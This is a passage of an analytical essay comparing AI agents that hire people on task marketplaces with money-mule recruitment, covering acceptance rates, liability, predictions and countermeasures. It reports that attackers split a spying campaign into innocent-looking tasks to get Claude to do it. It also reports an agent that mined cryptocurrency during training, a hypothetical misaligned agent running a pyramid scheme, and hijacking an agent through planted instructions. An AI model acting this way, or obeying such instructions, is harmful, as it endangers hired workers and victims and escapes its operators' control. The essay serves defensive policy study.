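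That example is hypothetical, but criminals have already used the technique on an AI model. Help Net Security's *The AI criminal mastermind is already hiring on gig platforms* reports that a Chinese state-sponsored group used Anthropic's Claude to carry out most of a spying campaign in 2025. The group posed as a security firm and split the attack into innocent-looking tasks that didn't reveal the whole plan to Claude.

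A reporter came across a harmless version on RentAHuman, the marketplace where AI agents hire people. According to Futurism's *Man Lets AI Rent His Body*, Reece Rogers of Wired applied to deliver flowers to Anthropic for $110 and got the job almost at once. He accepted it without knowing its purpose, and dropped it when he learned it was a publicity stunt for an AI startup.

We also have good evidence that some people won't check. Josh sent his passport to a company that had never interviewed him, and hundreds of Mechanical Turk workers ran a program they knew nothing about. Even openly dubious listings on RentAHuman drew applicants. Mehta and Deshkumar report 79 applications for a job helping with one-time login codes and 87 for one creating email accounts in bulk, compared with a median of 29 for all listings. These applicants could see what the task was, so they may have been willing rather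 than deceived. We don't know from either the mule record or the AI cases what share of people would accept an errand that only looked innocent.

The claim that somebody else must notice is the weakest of the three. Josh became suspicious on his own when the stock he was supposed to distribute never arrived. A fake job often has a flaw like this because the recruiter's story is false. If an agent describes an errand truthfully and leaves out only the reason, the worker may never find a flaw.

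In the AI cases so far, people have also been close enough to notice. *A apărut platforma unde roboții angajează oameni*, from the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3, describes an agent that hired a content creator from Mexico to release a captured lobster into the sea. The agent's operators say it made most of the decisions, including choosing him from dozens of applicants, but they supervised the whole process and relayed images it could not see directly. The worker then said he had not been paid, although the system showed a payment. An unpaid worker has a reason to complain, much as a fraud victim does, but a harmful agent that paid on time would avoid such complaints.

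### Where an errand differs from muling

A request to move money is itself a warning sign. Triodos Bank's *What is money muling* advises customers to refuse any job that asks them to open or use bank accounts to move money. Almost nobody loses honest work by following this rule. No such rule exists for other errands, because a ban on photographing buildings for strangers, for example, would rule out a good deal of honest work for estate agents and insurers.

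Banks also see mules' transfers and have a legal duty to report suspicious ones, and victims like Ellen complain. Help Net Security points out that a contractor photographing a building or a courier collecting a package from a storage unit triggers no alert. Such requests are common, and RentAHuman's home page, *Hire humans for any task*, suggests sending someone to inspect a storefront, collect a package or document an event.

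Organisations close to the people involved aren't always effective observers. Cardiff University's *Nearly half of money laundering offences in England and Wales* notes that the regulations requiring organisations to report suspected laundering do not cover universities, even though police consider students especially vulnerable to mule recruiters. A task marketplace may likewise see every message about an errand but have no duty to report anything.

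The recruiters differ too. Police can arrest a human recruiter but not software, and whoever runs the software can open a new account after losing an old one. An agent can also write to thousands of people at once, but it may leave better records than a recruiter who approaches teenagers in a park. RentAHuman attaches an account identifier to every listing, so a moderator who found one harmful errand could find all the others from that account, cancel them and warn the workers. This would be harder if the agent used many accounts.

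A lack of personal trust probably limits an AI recruiter more than the risk of arrest does. Most requests in the British survey came from someone the mule knew, and a listing can't reproduce that trust. In the survey by Jeffreson and colleagues, 48% of the 208 respondents said they would be unlikely to do something financially risky for a close friend or relative, yet 32% had moved money as an unpaid favour. Many of those favours may have seemed safe because a friend had asked.

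Months of online conversation might build similar trust, as romance fraudsters have shown. But when Rogers hesitated, the agent that hired him sent ten messages in 24 hours and then emailed him, according to The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing*. Mule recruiters also stay in constant contact, but usually with someone who already trusts them or believes in the job. Rogers did neither, and the messages put him off.

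Finally, AI agents don't seem to face the shortage of willing workers that, according to Florêncio and Herley, limited bank fraud. In early 2026, Financial Express' *Beyond the bot* reported more than 160,000 people on RentAHuman and only 81 agents posting jobs. The site now claims over 787,000 profiles. Creating a profile doesn't commit anyone to working, but Rogers received no offers even after he cut his rate to $5 an hour. For now, the number of agents seeking help seems to limit AI hiring much more than the supply of willing people.

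### If an agent needs only one helper

Money mule recruitment is an imperfect guide to AI hiring because a fraud network may need hundreds of mules, while an AI agent may need one person for an afternoon. That difference changes which safeguards work.

The median listing that Mehta and Deshkumar collected had 695 views. Suppose 700 different people read about an errand and each decides independently.

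| Share of readers who would accept | Average number who accept | Chance that at least one accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7 | 99.9% |
| 0.5% | 3.5 | 97% |
| 0.1% | 0.7 | 50% |

A campaign that cut the share of people willing to take part from 1% to 0.5% would halve the number of mules a fraud network recruited this way, but it would hardly affect an agent that needed only one helper. A tenfold reduction would still leave that agent with an even chance of finding one.

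Using fewer helpers also makes exposure less likely. If each helper has a 5% chance (an invented figure) of becoming suspicious and reporting the job, a scheme with 40 helpers has an 87% chance of at least one report, while a scheme with five has a 23% chance. The mule record probably overstates how hard it would be to recruit someone for a small errand and how likely discovery would be.

An agent may also not need to hire anyone. The group that misused Claude hired no strangers for the spying itself, as far as the published account shows. In *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), Joshua Krook of the University of Antwerp cites an agent at Alibaba that began mining cryptocurrency during training, although its task didn't call for it. Most jobs on RentAHuman didn't require physical presence either, since Mehta and Deshkumar report that 91.7% of listings allowed remote work. They count 14 on-site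 jobs, although that percentage implies about 25, but on-site jobs were rare by either count. If harmful agents can do nearly everything online, the mule record may correctly predict how they would hire people but cover only a small part of the danger.

### Honest employers also keep their reasons to themselves

A retailer looking for a store site might pay someone to count passersby at a corner and not say why, because a competitor could find out. If employers often withhold their purposes for good reasons, a hidden purpose is weak evidence of harm.

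Harmful errands are probably also rare, so any warning sign would raise mostly false alarms, as banks' warning signs for mules do. A marketplace that removed every flagged errand would be useless to honest employers.

This objection defeats any rule that treats secrecy as grounds for refusal, but it is weaker against a check on everything one requester has posted. A request for a photograph of a house could come from an insurer. That becomes unlikely if the same requester also asks when the resident leaves and which car is parked there at night. An individual worker can't compare these requests, but a marketplace can, unless the agent has spread them over several accounts or sites.

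Requiring agents to state the purpose of a task would help a little. An agent could lie, but the worker could compare the false statement with the task, and investigators could use it as evidence of deception. The American bank that made customers sign a form about forwarding money used much the same idea.

### Who is responsible when the recruiter is software

Under the English legal doctrine of innocent agency, someone who uses an unwitting person to commit a crime is as guilty as if he had committed it himself. In an old case, Saunders gave his wife a poisoned apple, and she handed it to their child, who died. The court held Saunders, but not his wife, responsible for murder.

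Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, asks what happens if an AI agent takes Saunders's place. The law does not treat an agent as a person or as capable of having a guilty mind, so responsibility can't simply pass from the worker to the agent. He considers in each of five scenarios whether the user, the agent, its developer or the hired worker would be criminally liable.

| Scenario | User | AI agent | Developer | Hired worker |
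|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent commits a crime nobody asked for | No | No | No | Depends on knowledge |
| The user orders a crime | Yes | No | Possibly, for negligence | Depends on knowledge |
| Nobody can identify the user | No | No | Unlikely | Depends on knowledge |
| Several users give instructions | Depends on intent | No | Unlikely | Depends on knowledge |
| Several agents share the work | Depends on intent | No | Very unlikely | Depends on knowledge |

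Krook finds clear liability in one of the twenty pairings of actor and scenario, liability that depends on knowledge, intent or negligence in ten, and no liability in nine. He doesn't explain how he sorted the uncertain entries, but his totals add up if both "unlikely" entries count as dependent and the "very unlikely" one counts as no liability.

The nine are less alarming than they sound. Five are the AI agent itself, which the law would treat as a tool and not prosecute. Another is the unidentified user, who may well be guilty but is hard to find, like many mule recruiters. The other three are the user and the developer when an agent goes wrong on its own, and the developer when several agents share the work. The pairings also aren't equally common, so the tally doesn't mean that 45% of such crimes would go unpunished.

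The remaining gap mainly concerns misalignment. If a criminal uses an agent to recruit Tom, the criminal is still responsible. In one of Krook's scenarios, however, a user tells an agent to make a lot of money, and it sets up an illegal pyramid scheme with workers hired online. The user did not intend a crime, and the developer did not foresee one. If the workers knew nothing either, nobody is guilty under Krook's analysis.

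Krook makes the worker's liability depend on knowledge in every scenario. In practice, an unwitting mule can still lose a bank account or receive a cease and desist notice, and a German court can convict a careless one. But arrests often don't lead to charges. Cardiff University reports 14,493 arrests for money laundering and 7,735 resulting charges, a little over half, although these figures cover all launderers, not only mules.

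A hired worker could therefore be innocent in Krook's table and still suffer for taking the job. Krook recognises this danger in cases where the user is anonymous, because the worker may be the only person police can identify, and police will have a strong incentive to find the worker responsible. Police who investigate muling have the same incentive, since the name on the account is the first one they have.

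To close the gap, Krook proposes holding both users and workers strictly liable, without proof of a guilty mind, when the risk is common knowledge. He also expects courts to develop a duty of reasonable care for workers who deal with AI agents. His example of a suspicious instruction, to accept a huge transfer of money, is muling, which banks already watch for. But in his example of a terrorist plot, one worker only buys a backpack, and reasonable care would not reveal the plot to that worker.

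The mule record gives more support to making organisations pay. British payment firms seem to have looked harder for mules once they had to share the cost of refunds, and they could see patterns that no individual customer could. The equivalent for AI hiring would be to make marketplaces and agent operators liable. Krook suggests something similar for users when he compares them to the keeper of a dangerous animal, who must pay for the harm it does even when not at fault.

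### Six predictions

The confidence levels here are judgements, not calculations. High confidence means about a nine in ten chance that the prediction is correct, moderate means about two in three, and low means only slightly better than even.

*An AI agent that posts an ordinary errand at a normal wage, without giving a reason, will usually find someone to do it.* Confidence is high whether the agent is misused or misaligned, because applicants see the same listing either way. Luna had no trouble attracting applicants for shop work, and many Mechanical Turk workers ran an unexplained program for a dollar or less. On RentAHuman, Mehta and Deshkumar found 4.8 applications per 100 views for listings posted through software and 5.5 for those posted through the website. The small difference is weak evidence about attitudes to AI, since the site labelled nearly all requesters as human, but the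 result shows that software can attract applicants. People under financial stress will probably accept more often, though confidence in this is only moderate. Researchers could test the main prediction by posting 100 harmless, unexplained errands on several ordinary job sites. The prediction would be wrong if people accepted fewer than half of them within a week.

*Helpers will rarely report a single errand, but some will become suspicious if the errands continue.* This applies to both situations and matters more for misalignment, where there may be no victim or bank to raise the alarm. Josh and Rachel began to doubt their recruiters when events stopped matching the story, while Suzanne made only one transfer and saw no further clues. But repetition can also reassure people, so confidence in this prediction is moderate. One mule whom Jeffreson and colleagues interviewed began with transfers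 of £20, which the recruiter called training, and after several "promotions" was moving more than £1,000 at a time. The gradual increase kept the person from doubting the job. An experiment could give some workers one errand and others five with the same hidden purpose. The prediction would be wrong if the second group asked no more questions and made no more reports than the first.

*An agent that first spends weeks in friendly contact will persuade more people to do something odd than a listing will.* This prediction mainly concerns misuse, because fraudsters already work this way and could hand the conversations to an agent. A misaligned agent could use the same method but would need it less for a simple errand. The evidence that trust helps recruitment is strong among people who know each other, weaker for friendships that exist only online, and almost absent for AI recruiters. Rogers's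 experience points the other way, though he had barely been in touch with the agent before it began to pester him. Confidence is moderate. The prediction would fail if volunteers who had talked to an AI for a month were no more likely to agree to a strange but harmless favour than people who saw the request in a listing.

*Punishing unwitting helpers will make fewer of them come forward without much reducing the number who accept.* A person who sees nothing wrong with a job has no reason to think a penalty applies, but will remember it after discovering the truth. Fear of the consequences already seems to keep some mules from seeking help. Punishment can also do other harm. A support worker told Jeffreson and colleagues about a young man who lost his bank account and then, apparently, turned to drug dealing. However, some former mules became more careful after suffering the consequences,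 and penalties may well deter people who know what they are helping with. Nobody has measured either effect, so confidence is equally low for misuse and misalignment. The prediction would be wrong if a country made hired workers strictly liable and harmful errands then fell sharply compared with similar countries, while workers reported as many as before.

*Payment firms will catch some AI-run muling but few other harmful errands.* Muling is misuse, and an agent doing it still has to move stolen money through accounts that banks monitor. Other errands may stem from misuse or misalignment, but either way the payment firm sees only a modest fee paid to a worker. Confidence in this prediction is high. It would be wrong if payment firms turned out to have raised the first alarm in more than a quarter of known cases with no stolen money.

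*Checking who posted a job will prevent more harm than checking how the advertisement reads.* An agent can rewrite a listing in seconds, and honest employers often write vague ones. Faking an identity is harder. Confidence is moderate for misuse, because recruiters have copied real companies before. It is low for misalignment, where the operator may be a respectable business that passes every check. Mehta and Deshkumar also describe a possibility, which they did not observe, in which an attacker takes control of someone else's agent by planting instructions in text it reads. The harmful job would then come from a verified account. The prediction would fail if harmful jobs fell no more on a marketplace that began verifying requesters than on a similar one that only screened the text.

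### Which countermeasures carry over

Job sites are the most promising place to check offers because the offers appear there before anyone accepts them. Former mules told Jeffreson and colleagues that sites should verify advertisements before publishing them. In 2024, a British scheme called JobsAware began to audit and certify recruitment websites that work against fake jobs, but only a few have joined. Auditors could check task marketplaces in a similar way, looking for groups of related errands as well as false employers.

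Marketplaces can turn people away. The JURIST commentator, a lawyer in Iran, learned while registering with RentAHuman that its jobs were not available in his country. A site that can exclude workers by country can also refuse to publish jobs from requesters who haven't proved who they are.

Verifying an employer has to involve more than looking up its name. Triodos Bank advises applicants to research an employer on Companies House, the British company register, or the review site Glassdoor. This would expose an invented company but not a stolen identity or a cloned website. A job site could contact the registered company and ask whether it posted the job. Doing this once for each employer would take less work and be more reliable than expecting every applicant to do it.

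Bank controls apply to AI-run muling with little change, but they have to cover the whole payment system. Westmore and Owen found that digital banks and other newer payment firms receive a disproportionate share of transactions from known mules. They want smaller firms and cryptocurrency services to join in data sharing.

When an errand involves no stolen money, the operator's own bill may be more useful than the bank's monitoring. RentAHuman takes payment through ordinary cards and bank transfers, according to JURIST, so an operator whose agent hires people should see the charges. The marketplace could add a plain list of what each person did and require the operator's approval before an agent hires anyone. Krook warns that people can't review every decision an agent makes and may approve too much out of habit. But an agent hires people far less often than it opens web pages, so approving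 each hire should be manageable. Requiring approval would help against misaligned or hijacked agents, but not against misuse, where the operator is the criminal.

Marketplaces could also share information about harmful requesters, so that an agent banned from one site couldn't continue on another. The UK government's action plan includes a pilot in which the City of London Police and Cifas share data on mules. A version for task marketplaces should concentrate on requesters, because a shared blacklist of workers would repeat one of the problems with fraud markers, which can stay on a mule's record for years after a few weeks' involvement.

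General awareness campaigns would work poorly for AI hiring, because nobody can describe an errand that an agent has yet to invent. A safe way to report doubts, which respondents to the British survey wanted for mules, would be more useful. Marketplaces are well placed to offer one. RentAHuman says it holds payments in escrow, so it could still pay workers who report an errand in good faith. Otherwise, people who took the job because they needed the money would lose it by reporting.
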